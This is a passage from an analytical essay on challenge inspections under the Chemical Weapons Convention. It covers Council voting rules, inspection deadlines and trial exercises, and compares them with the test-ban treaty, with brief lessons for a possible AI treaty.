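The states that worried about secrets got more time in return. The American draft of 1984 had required access within 24 hours. The 1992 draft allowed a state up to 120 hours, closer to the 144 hours one group had wanted than to the 72 hours another would have accepted. The chairman expected 48 hours to be normal, with 12 hours' notice and 36 hours to reach the perimeter, and said the longer period was for states that had unrelated reasons for delay. However, the draft did not require a state to give its reasons for rejecting the requested perimeter, so nothing limited the longer period to those states.

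The Conference on Disarmament's next version of the text kept the Council's 12-hour limit and the later limits of 24, 36, 72 and 108 hours. It changed only details, such as "within 12 hours" to "not later than 12 hours". All five limits are in the Convention today.

Asada cites arms control experts who thought a five-day delay tolerable, despite the time it gives to destroy evidence, because chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up and modern equipment can find traces in a reaction vessel even after thorough washing. On that view, the length of the delay matters less than whether managed access lets inspectors reach the vessel.

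### Why the draft avoided a verdict

The note by the Conference on Disarmament's chairman is also relevant to the Council's lack of a deadline for a verdict. Some delegations wanted the Council to take a formal decision after reviewing the inspectors' report, and others refused. The chairman wrote that his text let the Council take any necessary action but did not require a formal ruling, because others could misuse one as a public verdict.

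This weakens the argument of Trapp and of Dorn and Scott that the Council has an implied power to find a state in breach, but does not refute it. Lawyers give a treaty's text more weight than its drafters' notes, and the text requires the Council to address whether a breach has occurred. The lack of a deadline is easier to understand, though, because negotiators who could not agree that the Council should take a formal decision were unlikely to agree on a date for it.

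The note also links the fast start of inspections to the vague procedure for judging their results. The delegations that wanted the Secretariat to act on a request without questions would have given the Council no role before the inspection and no substantial role in judging the results. Their distrust of the Council helped produce the blocking vote and gave them little reason to want a strong procedure for reaching verdicts.

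### The test-ban treaty's approving vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It is not in force, because 44 listed states must all ratify it first and some have not. Its own Executive Council has 51 members. Under Article IV, the council has 96 hours from receiving a request to decide whether to send inspectors, and approval requires at least 30 votes in favour. If the vote falls short, preparations stop.

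Before the vote, the treaty's Director-General asks the suspected state for clarification, and the state has 72 hours to reply. Members can also look at data from a worldwide network of sensors that pick up the shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces of an explosion. No single government controls this evidence. Requiring a vote to approve an inspection therefore makes more sense here than in the chemical weapons Council, which may know little beyond what the requesting state has chosen to tell it.

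Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors must reach the point of entry within six days of the council receiving the request. If members take all 96 hours to decide, inspectors have 48 hours for the journey. Speed matters because some evidence decays. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground test, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no such limit, so the test-ban treaty has the firmer arrival deadline, although its vote is more demanding.

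| Step | Deadline | Votes needed | If the votes are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the inspection | 96 hours after the council receives the request | 30 to approve | No inspection |
| Arrive at the point of entry | 6 days after the council receives the request | None | Not applicable |
| Send a progress report | 25 days after approval | 26 to stop the inspection, within 72 hours of the report | The inspection continues |
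| Extend the inspection past 60 days | 72 hours after the inspectors ask | 26 to approve | The inspection ends |
| Conclude whether there was a breach | No date | Not specified for this step | No finding |

The test-ban treaty therefore uses both kinds of vote. Members must vote to approve an inspection before it starts, but once the inspectors have sent their progress report, the inspection continues unless members vote to stop it. A state's allies can keep inspectors out if 22 members vote no, abstain or stay away. After the progress report, they need 26 members to vote to end the inspection. The drafters evidently thought that an inspection already approved by 30 members should not need 30 votes again to continue.

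Test-ban inspectors also get far more time than the 84 hours allowed for a challenge inspection. According to the American government's commentary *On-Site Inspections*, an inspection can last 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension. It can also cover a larger area, up to 1,000 square kilometres, because the sensors can locate an underground explosion only roughly. A team may have 40 members, or more during drilling. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot object to an inspector once it has received notice.

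Even if an inspection gets thirty votes, the inspectors may not see everything. *On-Site Inspections* notes that the inspected state makes the final decision on access, much as it does under managed access in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### One divided council under both rules

Suppose a government asks for an inspection and the council splits into thirds. One third supports the accused state, another supports the accuser, and the rest abstain to avoid offending either. Neither party to the dispute has a seat. The chemical weapons Council has 41 members, so its groups would have 14, 14 and 13.

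| | Chemical weapons Council | Test-ban council |
|---|---|---|
| Members who support the accused | 14 | 17 |
| Members who support the accuser | 14 | 17 |
| Members who abstain | 13 | 17 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve the inspection |
| Votes cast for that | 14 | 17 |
| Result | Inspectors go | Inspectors stay at home |

The same division of opinion gives opposite results. In the chemical weapons Council, the accused state would still lose if it won over every member that had abstained, because

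14 + 13 = 27,

which is four short of 31. In the test-ban council, the accuser would have to win over 13 of the 17 members that had abstained, and would have four days to do it.

The result depends on which side an abstention helps and has little to do with the size of the councils. If the test-ban council used the chemical weapons rule, stopping an inspection would take the votes of 39 of its 51 members, and the accused state would have only 17. Many governments prefer not to choose sides in a dispute between two others, especially if one of them is a large trading partner. Their abstentions help the inspection go ahead if the council must vote to block it, but help the accused state if the council must vote to approve it.

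Real members would know the voting rule and might vote differently. Some of the 13 that abstained on the chemical weapons Council could do so comfortably because they expected the inspection to happen anyway. If the inspection needed a vote to approve it, they would have to support it openly. A few might, but changing the result would take most of them.

The blocking vote helps the accuser less once the inspectors have reported, because a finding of breach needs 28 votes. If the same 14 members supported a finding and all 13 abstainers joined them, the total would be 27, one vote short. Even if inspectors set out within hours of the request and reported on time, the Council could still be unable to act on their report.

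### The case for an approving vote

Supporters of a vote to approve can argue that it gives an inspection more authority. The three largest regional groups on the test-ban council have 29 seats between them, so an inspection needs support from at least four of the six regions. A government inspected on those terms would find it hard to call the inspectors agents of its rivals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, nine Western members could be enough to send inspectors to a country in Africa or Asia. That country might well describe the visit as harassment and use managed access to show the team as little as possible.

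Requiring a vote to approve an inspection also protects states from abusive requests before any harm is done. Article IX of the Convention allows the Council to charge a state for an abusive request, but only after inspectors have been inside the site, and the charge cannot undo what they learned there. Governments with sensitive facilities may be more willing to join a treaty if a council can turn a request down. The test-ban treaty goes further and allows its council to suspend a state's right to request inspections if that state has made a frivolous or abusive request.

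However, a council that can reject unfounded inspection requests can also reject justified ones. A third of its members may be allies of the accused state, and some of the others may want to avoid being inspected themselves one day. The accused state can also present a refusal as proof of innocence, although it shows only that fewer than 30 governments voted yes.

Requiring a vote to approve an inspection also makes it harder for a government to act on secret evidence. To win 30 votes in four days, the accusing government would probably have to show others its satellite pictures or informants' reports, and some of them might pass these on to the accused. The test-ban treaty reduces this problem with its shared network of sensors. An AI agreement that requires an approving vote would need a similar source of evidence. Without one, a government that learned of a secret training run from a spy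 might decide to keep quiet.

The better reply to the fear of abuse is that an inspection only establishes facts. It makes sense to require broad support for a decision that a state has broken a treaty, since sanctions may follow. Requiring nearly as much support for an inspection is harder to justify, particularly when managed access already protects unrelated secrets.

Neither rule has yet been applied in a real dispute. The test-ban council cannot meet until the treaty enters into force, and no government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though requiring a vote to block an inspection makes one very hard to stop.

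## Trial inspections, and why no real one has been requested

No country has requested a real challenge inspection, so the evidence on how the timetable works comes from exercises. By 2002 at least eight countries, among them Brazil, India, Pakistan and the United States, had held trial inspections. Their teams had only about ten people, and a large military or industrial site would need many more. In May 2002 the Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought 28 experts from eight countries to Washington for three days to work through a bigger inspection on paper. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) reproduces the scenario and summarises the discussion. The organisers wrote the host country's moves in advance, so the exercise shows what the rules allow a reluctant state to do, but not how many states would do it.

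### A fictional inspection in July 2002

In the scenario, the United States suspects an invented country, the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon, of making chemical weapons at a state-owned complex called Chamberlain. The site covers about 700 acres and has about 50 structures, and the country has declared none of its plants. An American paediatrician who used to work there says a Chamberlain employee told her about a plant making "gas warfare agents", but she does not know his name. The United States has also intercepted a call in which two managers argue about a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order. One of the chemicals is an ingredient of nerve agents. Infrared images show unusual activity at night.

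| Date and time | Event | Hours since the first inspectors landed | Limit in the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July, 07:45 | The United States delivers its request | | None |
| 1 July, 13:00 | The Council meets and lacks the votes to stop the inspection | | 12 hours after the request |
| 2 July, 17:00 | An advance team of four lands | 0 | None |
| 3 July, 09:00 | The host proposes a different perimeter | 16 | 24 |
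| 3 July, 21:00 | The two sides agree on the perimeter | 28 | 72 hours after the team reaches the host's perimeter |
| 4 July, 02:00 | The whole team reaches the site | 33 | 36 |
| 7 July, 05:00 | The inspectors go in | 108 | 108 |
| 10 July, 17:00 | The inspection ends | 192 | 84 hours after access |

The Secretariat wanted to send 30 inspectors, but it had no aircraft, could not find a charter and had to use commercial flights that were nearly full. Four inspectors went ahead, and the other 26 landed a day later with about six tonnes of equipment. The host took advantage of the delay by refusing to let the advance team leave the airport until everyone had arrived and its officials had examined the equipment, which the Convention allows. The Secretariat had accepted the host's perimeter, with one small change, within an hour of seeing it, but the team did not set off until hour 28. After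 a five-hour drive, it reached the site three hours before the deadline.

By then the two sides had agreed on the perimeter, so they no longer needed the 72 hours the treaty allows for negotiating it. The host still kept the inspectors outside until hour 108. The Convention requires a state to give access "as soon as possible", and within 108 hours at most. The US Department of Defense nevertheless regarded the full 108 hours as the inspected state's absolute right, a view Tucker calls controversial. To keep such long waits exceptional, a treaty would have to require the state to justify them.

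The host also kept the American observer away from the inspectors by putting him on a different floor of the airport hotel, with military police by the lifts and stairs. This matters because a requesting state can give its observer details that it left out of the request, and the team may need them to decide which buildings to visit first.

Once the inspectors were inside, the host used up their 84 hours. On the second day they found that it had told all the workers to stay at home. Officials presented this as a way to give the team freer access, but it left one manager to interview, and the inspectors lost time while people looked for keys. On the third day they asked to see a research laboratory with 15 rooms. The host cited confidential government work and let them enter five rooms, chosen at random by number. All five were empty. If a single room had held the evidence, the chance of missing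 it would have been

10/15, or two in three.

On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it. The host refused because the inspectors had already seen their five rooms. On the last day, it also refused to let them sample drums that seemed to contain chemical waste. It offered samples of the site's treated waste water instead, and required the inspectors to analyse them with software that hides most of the results. The tests found no chemicals from the Convention's strictest list or their breakdown products.

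The inspectors had seen at least part of every building, found nothing conclusive and still had unanswered questions. When the Council met to review their report, the host's deputy foreign minister called the inspection request frivolous and abusive, and demanded that the United States pay his country's expenses, its lost profits and punitive damages. The scenario ends there. The host had met every deadline, but 28 governments seem unlikely to have voted for a finding of breach on that report.

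### What the experts concluded

The experts did not expect even a well-run inspection to produce proof. They thought a violator would almost certainly refuse to open a building full of chemical shells, because refusing would do it less harm than being found out. At most, inspectors could hope to find a "whiff of cordite", a pattern of oddities the host could not explain. The experts therefore wanted the requesting state to say at the outset that it was using an agreed procedure to clear up a concern, and that a failure to find proof would not show that the other state was complying.

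Several participants thought the team should not have accepted the random choice of rooms. The method works best when the spaces look alike and serve the same purpose, like the bunkers in the British trials. They argued that in a laboratory, the inspectors should first have walked through the whole building with the doors open and then picked five rooms to examine.

Laboratory work limits an inspection as much as the host does. The Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site: two of soil or surface residue, two or three of liquids and one or two of waste water. Unpacking and testing the equipment takes four to six hours, and to be sure of results before it leaves, the team should collect its samples at least 48 hours before the end. That leaves

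84 − 48 = 36 hours

to find the right places to sample. The request to open the drums came on the last day, so the results might well have come too late even if the host had agreed. At its strictest setting, the software that protects trade secrets tells the chemist only whether a chemical from the strictest list is present, without naming it. It does not report unlisted compounds, so a newly invented nerve agent would not show up. The experts suggested analysing samples without the software while the host's officials watched.

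According to Tucker, the OPCW also considered the record of departing traffic that the host keeps before the inspectors take over "utterly lacking in credibility". In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, and the inspectors could check only tankers and large trucks carrying drums. A larger perimeter also helps the host, because the inspectors have more ground to search and there are more places to hide things.

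John Walker, of the British Foreign Office, told the workshop what Britain had learned from trial inspections of its own government sites. A host that prepared carefully could offer some form of access to even the most sensitive building. Hosts did better when they checked their answers before giving them and met the inspectors twice a day to sort out problems. A host that was too helpful could make the inspectors suspect that it was steering them. In one exercise, an observer tried to collect intelligence and the host confined him to a small room. He then called a press conference and accused the host of hiding something. Walker advised inspectors to decide early which buildings mattered most and to follow paper records through the site, since the 84-hour inspection period runs day and night.

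Other exercises exposed simpler weaknesses. In a trial in Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit specialists in examining computers, whom an AI inspectorate would almost certainly need.

Most of these problems would shrink with practice, and the participants agreed that one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the treaty. These experts thought challenge inspections should be more routine, which opponents of quotas had not wanted ten years earlier. An AI treaty could require a few short-notice inspections each year, whether or not anyone had made an accusation, so that inspectors stayed in practice and a visit carried less stigma.

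### How ready the inspectors are now

In July 2025 the OPCW's Director-General told the Council that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997. Nor had any state requested the treaty's formal investigation of an alleged chemical attack. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, recalls in Thakur and Haru's book that in 1992 some people predicted at least three or four requests a year in the treaty's early years.

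The Secretariat continues to train for a request. In the year to July 2025, 11 new inspectors qualified for challenge inspections and other missions, and 16 people attended a practical workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of attacks. Thirteen inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia, and 18 took a UK-funded course in diplomatic negotiation. A situation centre can support teams abroad around the clock, and the Secretariat keeps equipment ready to leave within the Convention's time limits. The Director-General's list for the year does not include a rehearsal of the whole procedure, from the request to the Council's review. Mathews mentions one earlier exercise that covered all of it, including a special session of the Council.

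Staff numbers may be a tighter constraint than training. The 2002 scenario assumed 200 inspectors. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) puts the number at about 100, so a team of 30 would take almost a third of them. Inspectors can normally serve no more than seven years, which makes it harder to keep experienced people. Since November 2024 the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors, and he reports that this has helped noticeably.

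Most of the problems he asks member states to fix concern getting into the country. The figures are for 31 May 2025, when the Convention had 193 members.

| What the Convention requires of each member | States that had done it | States that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years | 144 had issued or promised them, or required no visa | 29 gave visas for a year or less; 20 had not replied or gave incomplete information |
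| Name the points of entry for inspectors | 142 | 51 |
| Provide a standing clearance number for unscheduled aircraft | 51 permanently and 15 year by year; 28 more had explained how to speed one up | 99 |
| Say which radio frequencies inspectors may use | 86 had provided frequencies or information about them | 107 |

These gaps affect the journey, which has no time limit in hours, so a team can lose days waiting for visas or landing permission without the suspected state missing a deadline. In 2025 the Director-General was still asking governments to provide aircraft at short notice, 23 years after the Washington scenario, in which 30 inspectors travelled on four commercial flights. An AI treaty could avoid much of this delay by making visas and landing rights a condition of membership.

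### American accusations against Iran

The workshop took place while the United States was accusing Iran of breaking the Convention. American intelligence officials had told Congress that Iran still held "several thousand metric tons" of chemical agent, according to Tucker's 2001 article *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* Iran denied it. In January 2002 John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to settle such concerns. By the time of the workshop, the United States had not requested one, and neither had Cuba, which accused the United States of violations at its Guantánamo Bay base.

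The Council's vote does not explain the American decision. According to the workshop's list, both countries sat on the Council in mid-2002, so the other nine Western members could have made sure the inspection went ahead.

Tucker's 2001 article suggests two possible reasons why the United States had not requested an inspection of Iran. It may not have wanted to reveal how it got its information, or it may have feared that Iran would demand an inspection of an American site in return. Congress and the Clinton administration had made the second problem worse. The American law that put the Convention into effect allows the president to refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the treaty gives states no such right. If the United States had requested an inspection, Iran could have claimed the same exemption, and the United States would have found it hard to object.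 Tucker wanted President George W. Bush to promise not to use this power.

Iran and five other states, including China and Russia, also argued that a government had to exhaust every form of consultation before requesting an inspection. The convention's text does not support them. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that the European Union replied by citing the drafting history. An earlier version said that states "shall make every effort" to settle doubts among themselves, and the negotiators softened this to "should, whenever possible". Even so, the Washington experts thought that many governments would take a request without earlier private talks as a "slap in the face". But such talks give a violator time to remove evidence before any of the inspection deadlines start.

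### The strikes on Syria in April 2018

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on a residential building in Douma, a Syrian town that rebels still held, and about 43 people died. A week later the United States, France and the United Kingdom fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Seventy-six of the missiles hit the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, asks why governments that knew enough to bomb these sites did not ask the OPCW to inspect them.

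OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah under a November 2016 Council order for inspections there twice a year, and their visit in November 2017 found no listed chemicals or prohibited activity. But these were not challenge inspections, and Syria had considerable control over their timing. Syria learned on 19 January 2017 that the first team would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to set out, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February, 37 days after the original notice. A challenge inspection with the minimum notice would have given Syria five days at most.

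The inspectors also did not see every area on that first visit, although the Council had ordered unrestricted access to all buildings and rooms. Greengarden argues that a challenge inspection would have added an American observer and a record of vehicles leaving the site. He is right that a fixed deadline would have made it harder to move evidence. The deadline would have helped less with chlorine, because the Council would still have had to decide what any cylinders at Barzah were for.

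The three governments also wanted to act quickly. If they had requested an inspection on the morning of 8 April and it had followed the Washington scenario, inspectors would have entered Barzah on 14 April, the day of the strikes. The final report would have been due by 17 May, and the Council would have had no deadline after that. The strikes were meant to punish and to warn, and a report in May would not have served either purpose well. But this urgency does not explain why nobody requested an inspection in the months before or after the attack.

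Syria had also been subject to a simpler procedure since 2013. Bertha describes a Council decision, made as Syria joined the Convention, that let any member name a site it linked to the Syrian weapons programme. The Secretariat would then inspect the site without delay, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or could settle the matter by consultation. Bertha found no record that anyone had used this procedure either, so the formalities of a challenge inspection are unlikely to be the main reason governments have not requested one.

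### Weighing the explanations

The fear of exposing intelligence sources explains the lack of a request better for Iran than for Syria. A request has to describe the concern, but the Washington experts noted that it can fall far short of proof and need not name any source. They also warned that whatever the Council hears is likely to leak, and that inspectors need fairly precise information to search well. The United States may have been unable to give precise information about Iran without exposing an informant. In Syria, the missile strikes had already revealed which buildings the United States suspected. Greengarden adds that thousands of videos from Syria were public, though videos of victims show that an attack took place, not where the weapon was made.

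Fear of a retaliatory request probably matters most to countries with many secret sites. Greengarden suggests that several governments could make a request together, so that no single one becomes the target of retaliation, and he expects the Council to reject a baseless request from Syria as frivolous. But if Syria had demanded an inspection in the United States, ten other Council members could have saved the request by abstaining, and Syria and its allies might well have found ten. The rule protects spiteful requests as well as justified ones. Managed access limits the damage, and the British trials suggest that a well-prepared host can protect its secrets. Still, the host has to pay for the preparation and may have to repeat it for the next request.

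A clean result is a more serious risk. Masahiko Asada, whom Greengarden quotes, warns that an inspection could serve to declare a state innocent while others still suspect it. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a state has a secret weapons plant and thinks that inspectors would find proof in three cases out of ten if the plant exists. If they find nothing, the government should still be

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 0.74, or 74% sure.

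The numbers are invented, but they show how little a clean result should change the government's mind when inspectors are unlikely to find proof. Other governments and the press might still treat it as proof of innocence. Two inspections without adverse findings at Barzah had a similar effect, giving critics a reason to question the strikes. A government that already feels sure can easily decide that an inspection is not worth the risk.

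States also have easier alternatives. Mathews notes that several settled their concerns by asking questions, and that the United States preferred to raise its suspicions in bilateral talks. States still often choose such alternatives. In the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026), France wrote to the Council about a joint clarification request it had helped make 60 days earlier. In the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, British diplomats pressed Sudan to publish its own investigation of reported chemical attacks. Members set up special investigations for attacks in Syria. The OPCW (2026) lists five reports by January 2026 that named those responsible, four of which blamed the Syrian armed forces.

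These alternatives can do only part of what a challenge inspection can. An investigation of an attack starts where people were hurt, while a challenge inspection can examine a factory or storage site before anyone uses the weapon. An AI treaty would need challenge inspections more than investigations after the fact, because its purpose would be to stop a training run before it finished.

Protection by a great power cannot stop a challenge inspection, since no state has a veto on the Council. Greengarden counts 12 Council members, including the United States, that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the 2018 strikes. Without them, the Council had only

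41 − 12 = 29 possible votes to block an inspection,

two fewer than it needed. Protection matters afterwards. Russia and China had used their vetoes in the UN Security Council to block sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons, and in 2017 Russia also ended the mandate of a joint UN and OPCW body that had held Syria responsible for attacks. A government thinking about a request could expect a hard inspection, probably an ambiguous report, and no sanctions from the Security Council even if the report was clear.

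The need to protect secret sources and the fear of retaliation seem the likeliest reasons the United States did not request an inspection in Iran, while in Syria the low value of any result probably mattered more. The inspection deadlines start only when a government makes a request, so in both cases they did nothing to shorten the time between suspicion and a finding, even though inspectors could have been on site within days of a request.

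The lack of requests also makes a first request less likely. The Washington experts noted that the gap between routine and challenge inspections had widened since 1997, because inspectors had made hundreds of routine visits. Tucker predicted in a 2001 article that the longer governments waited, the more politically charged a first request would become and the more proof others would demand. Twenty years later, Bertha added that a first inspection would attract huge attention and unrealistic hopes. A government would now probably want much more evidence before making a request, though the treaty requires no more than it did in 1997.

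### Whether an unused right still deters

The lack of requests might also be a sign of success. In his chapter of Thakur and Haru's book, Asada argues that the main purpose of challenge inspections is deterrence. If inspectors can go anywhere at short notice and sanctions may follow, a government might decide not to start a weapons programme. Bertha accepts that the right to request an inspection may deter without being used, but expects the effect to weaken over time.

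The absence of requests does not show whether the right to request an inspection deters violations, because there would be none whether the right deterred every violator or no violator took it seriously. The files and former officials of governments that have fallen or changed course could provide better evidence. If the right deterred those governments, some officials should remember plans they dropped or kept small for fear of an inspection. If it did not, the files should show secret work continuing at sites that other states already suspected.

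Syria comes closest to such a test. It was open to a challenge inspection from the time it joined the Convention in 2013. The OPCW's Secretariat has consistently reported that Syria's first declaration of its weapons was inaccurate and incomplete, and OPCW investigators have blamed the country's armed forces for attacks. The right to request an inspection clearly did not deter that government. But Syria was at war and protected by Russia, so its case is a poor guide to other states that may have considered a weapons programme and decided against it. The authorities that took over in December 2024 could find out whether their predecessors ever worried about a challenge inspection or made plans to defeat one.

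States' preparations are weaker evidence. The 51 states that have not named an airport for inspectors evidently do not expect them soon, but many may have nothing to hide and no rival likely to accuse them. The OPCW's Director-General said in October 2025 that the number of alleged chemical attacks had grown in recent years. That is a bad sign for deterrence in general, but it does not show the separate effect of challenge inspections, which are especially valuable for finding hidden production and stockpiles.

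A first request would provide the clearest evidence of whether the threat of an inspection still has force. It would have some if other suspected states then corrected their declarations or invited inspectors in, but very little if they copied the host in the Washington scenario, which kept the inspectors outside until hour 108 and sent the workers home.

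## Ten-day questions to Russia in 2021 and to Sudan since 2025

Governments that suspected Russia and Sudan of using chemical weapons sent them clarification requests, which a state must answer within 10 days. Requests under paragraph 2 of Article IX go directly to the suspected state, and those under paragraph 4 go through the Council. Russia and Sudan both replied quickly, but their replies did not settle whether they had used chemical weapons.

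### Forty-five states question Russia

Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition politician, survived a poisoning in August 2020. Western governments blamed Russia and identified the poison as a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents first made in the Soviet Union. The European Union imposed sanctions on six Russian officials and a Moscow research institute that October. A year later, the United Kingdom sent Russia formal questions under paragraph 2 on behalf of 45 states. The table follows the exchange as Jakob records it in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*.

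| Date in 2021 | What happened | Days since the first request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | The United Kingdom sends the questions | 0 |
| 7 October | Russia replies with questions of its own | 2 |
| 18 October | France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom reply to Russia | 13 |
| 2 November | Russia calls for more information | 28 |
| 5 November | The United Kingdom repeats the original questions | 31 |
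| 15 November | Russia again responds with questions | 41 |

The 45 states asked what Russia had done to explain the poisoning, what it planned to do next and what its own investigation had found. They also asked about a technical assistance visit, in which OPCW experts come at a government's invitation. The OPCW had made such a visit to Germany, where doctors treated Navalny, but not to Russia.

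Russia did not address these points directly. It asked about people on Navalny's flight to Berlin, a possible piece of evidence held by Germany, the formula of the chemical in his samples and video of the OPCW's visit to Germany. It said it needed this information to decide whether to open a criminal investigation. Jakob reports that each side considered the other's replies insufficient and that nobody had officially investigated the case by December 2021.

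Russia's first note arrived eight days before the deadline, and its last came on the tenth day after Britain repeated its questions. A list of counter-questions plainly does not settle a doubt, but nobody was responsible for rejecting it. Russia could also use the procedure against its accusers. If its note of 7 October counted as a clarification request, the four Western governments answered a day late, because the tenth day fell on a Sunday.

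The questions showed how many governments would sign a formal request. The United States also backed the questions in a statement carried by HSToday. At the Conference that November, 55 states joined a statement on the case, 10 fewer than the 65 needed to call a special session. The 60-day wait for a special session starts only with a request to the Council, so the 2021 questions never started it.

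### A second poisoning and a second request

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026, the United Kingdom, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands said that Russia had killed him with epibatidine, a rare frog toxin. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026) reports that Russia called this an absurd insinuation and said it was ready for an expert discussion based on facts.

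This time the five governments went through the Council. They submitted their request under paragraph 4 on 5 March, and the chairman sent it to Russia the same day, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW published Russia's reply in *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) on 13 March, the last day of the Council's session, so Russia took at most eight days to respond. According to TASS, Russia's ambassador had meanwhile told the Council that someone could have added the toxin to the samples while they were in the West.

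Germany (2026) told the Council that the second poisoning revealed an undeclared chemical weapons programme, separate from the one that made novichoks. Challenge inspections are best suited to finding undeclared production, yet the five governments asked only for answers. FDD (2026), an American think tank, had urged them in February to request a technical assistance visit to verify their claims. It also wanted the United States and its partners to push for an OPCW investigation in Russia.

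The Council decided "to remain seized of the matter", the diplomatic phrase for keeping an item open. France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, 60 days after the request. From that day, any of the five could seek a special session of the Conference without claiming urgency. The OPCW filed France's note as a paper for the Council's next regular session, two months away.

### Three African states question Sudan

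Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. On 16 January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, alleging that his forces had used chemical weapons. Kimball (2026) notes in *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* that the United States published no evidence. The State Department formally determined on 24 April that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024. allAfrica's *African Human Rights Commission Urges Further Probe* (2026) dates the formal accusation to May. Sudan denied the accusation and complained that the United States had not raised it through the OPCW.

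On 29 May Sudan announced a national committee to investigate. The United States did not send a clarification request, but three African states did, under paragraph 4.

| Date | What happened | Days since Mauritania's request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2025 | Mauritania asks for clarification | 0 |
| 11 June | Chad does the same | 7 |
| 13 June | Guinea-Bissau supports both requests | 9 |
| 16 June | Benin asks for clarification | 12 |
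| 17 June | Date of the note sending the requests to Sudan | 13 |
| 23 June | The Council's chairman circulates Sudan's answers | 19 |
| 11 July | The Council keeps the matter open | 37 |
| 9 October | Human Rights Watch cites a France 24 investigation | 127 |
| 7 July 2026 | The Council session that receives Sudan's interim report begins | 398 |
| 5 September | *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* publish investigations | 458 |
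| 8 October | Sputnik reports Sudan's latest denial at the Council | 491 |
| 23 November | The Director-General offers help with Sudan's investigation | 537 |

Mauritania (2025) asked whether anyone had used or deployed chemical weapons in the war, and whether Sudan had any or knew of any on its territory. In its longest question, Mauritania asked how the committee would remain impartial, given that Sudan's foreign ministry had already said that it "does not believe" the allegations. It also asked Sudan for a timetable and progress reports, and to identify any measures, such as independent investigators, that would let others check the results.

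The Council seems to have been slower than Sudan at this stage. The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) cites a note of 17 June that forwarded all three requests. By the dates on the documents, this was 13 days after Mauritania's request, six after Chad's and one after Benin's, although the Convention allows 24 hours for forwarding. The requests may have arrived later than those dates, and Mauritania had replaced an earlier version of its request. All members had Sudan's answers six days after the forwarding note, well within the 10 days Sudan was allowed.

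The Council discussed the answers at its July session, where Mauritania, Chad, Benin, Sudan, the United States and several others spoke. It noted the questions and answers and decided to keep the matter open. Stephen Lillie, a British official, urged Sudan to carry out the thorough investigation it had promised (Lillie, in *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). This left Sudan, the accused government, to investigate itself with no deadline.

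Fernando Arias, then Director-General, gave the Council little reason to do more. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), he said the Secretariat was watching Sudan closely but had received nothing "sufficiently substantiated" about the allegations. The United States had been confident enough to impose sanctions, so either it had not shared its evidence with the Secretariat or the Secretariat had found it unconvincing.

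### Sudan's committee

Burhan had said the committee was to submit its report "immediately", according to *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026). An interim report reached the Council in July 2026, more than 13 months after Sudan announced the committee. The committee said it had reviewed information, inspected sites and interviewed people, and had found no evidence for the allegations in the places it examined. According to Sudan Tribune, a Sudanese delegation said the war had made the committee's work difficult.

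The American ambassador, Nicole Shampaine, told the same session that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024 and was still in breach in 2025. She said a domestic committee could not replace independent verification and called on Sudan to give the Secretariat "unhindered, transparent access". New American sanctions took effect on 20 July, including a ban on flights to and from the United States by airlines that Sudan's government owns.

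Sudan replied on 23 July that the United States had provided no physical or technical evidence. It said it had invited American experts to investigate on the ground, through a joint mechanism between the two governments, and had received no response. But Sudan Tribune's *Sudan says U.S. ignored offer to verify chemical weapons allegations* (2026) also reports that Sudan's envoy told the UN Security Council in June that an American team had already visited four sites and collected samples. Both statements can be true only if the unanswered invitation was for a further visit.

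Sudan's procedural complaint is weak, because the Convention encourages consultation but does not oblige the United States to go through the OPCW before imposing its own sanctions. Sudan had a better case for asking to see the evidence, at least in 2025, when the Director-General had not received any substantial evidence either.

The two governments were also holding talks outside the Council, with no deadlines. The UK welcomed those talks in its October 2025 *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Such talks can settle a dispute more easily than a public exchange of notes, but these also gave the Council a reason to wait.

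### What journalists and former inspectors found

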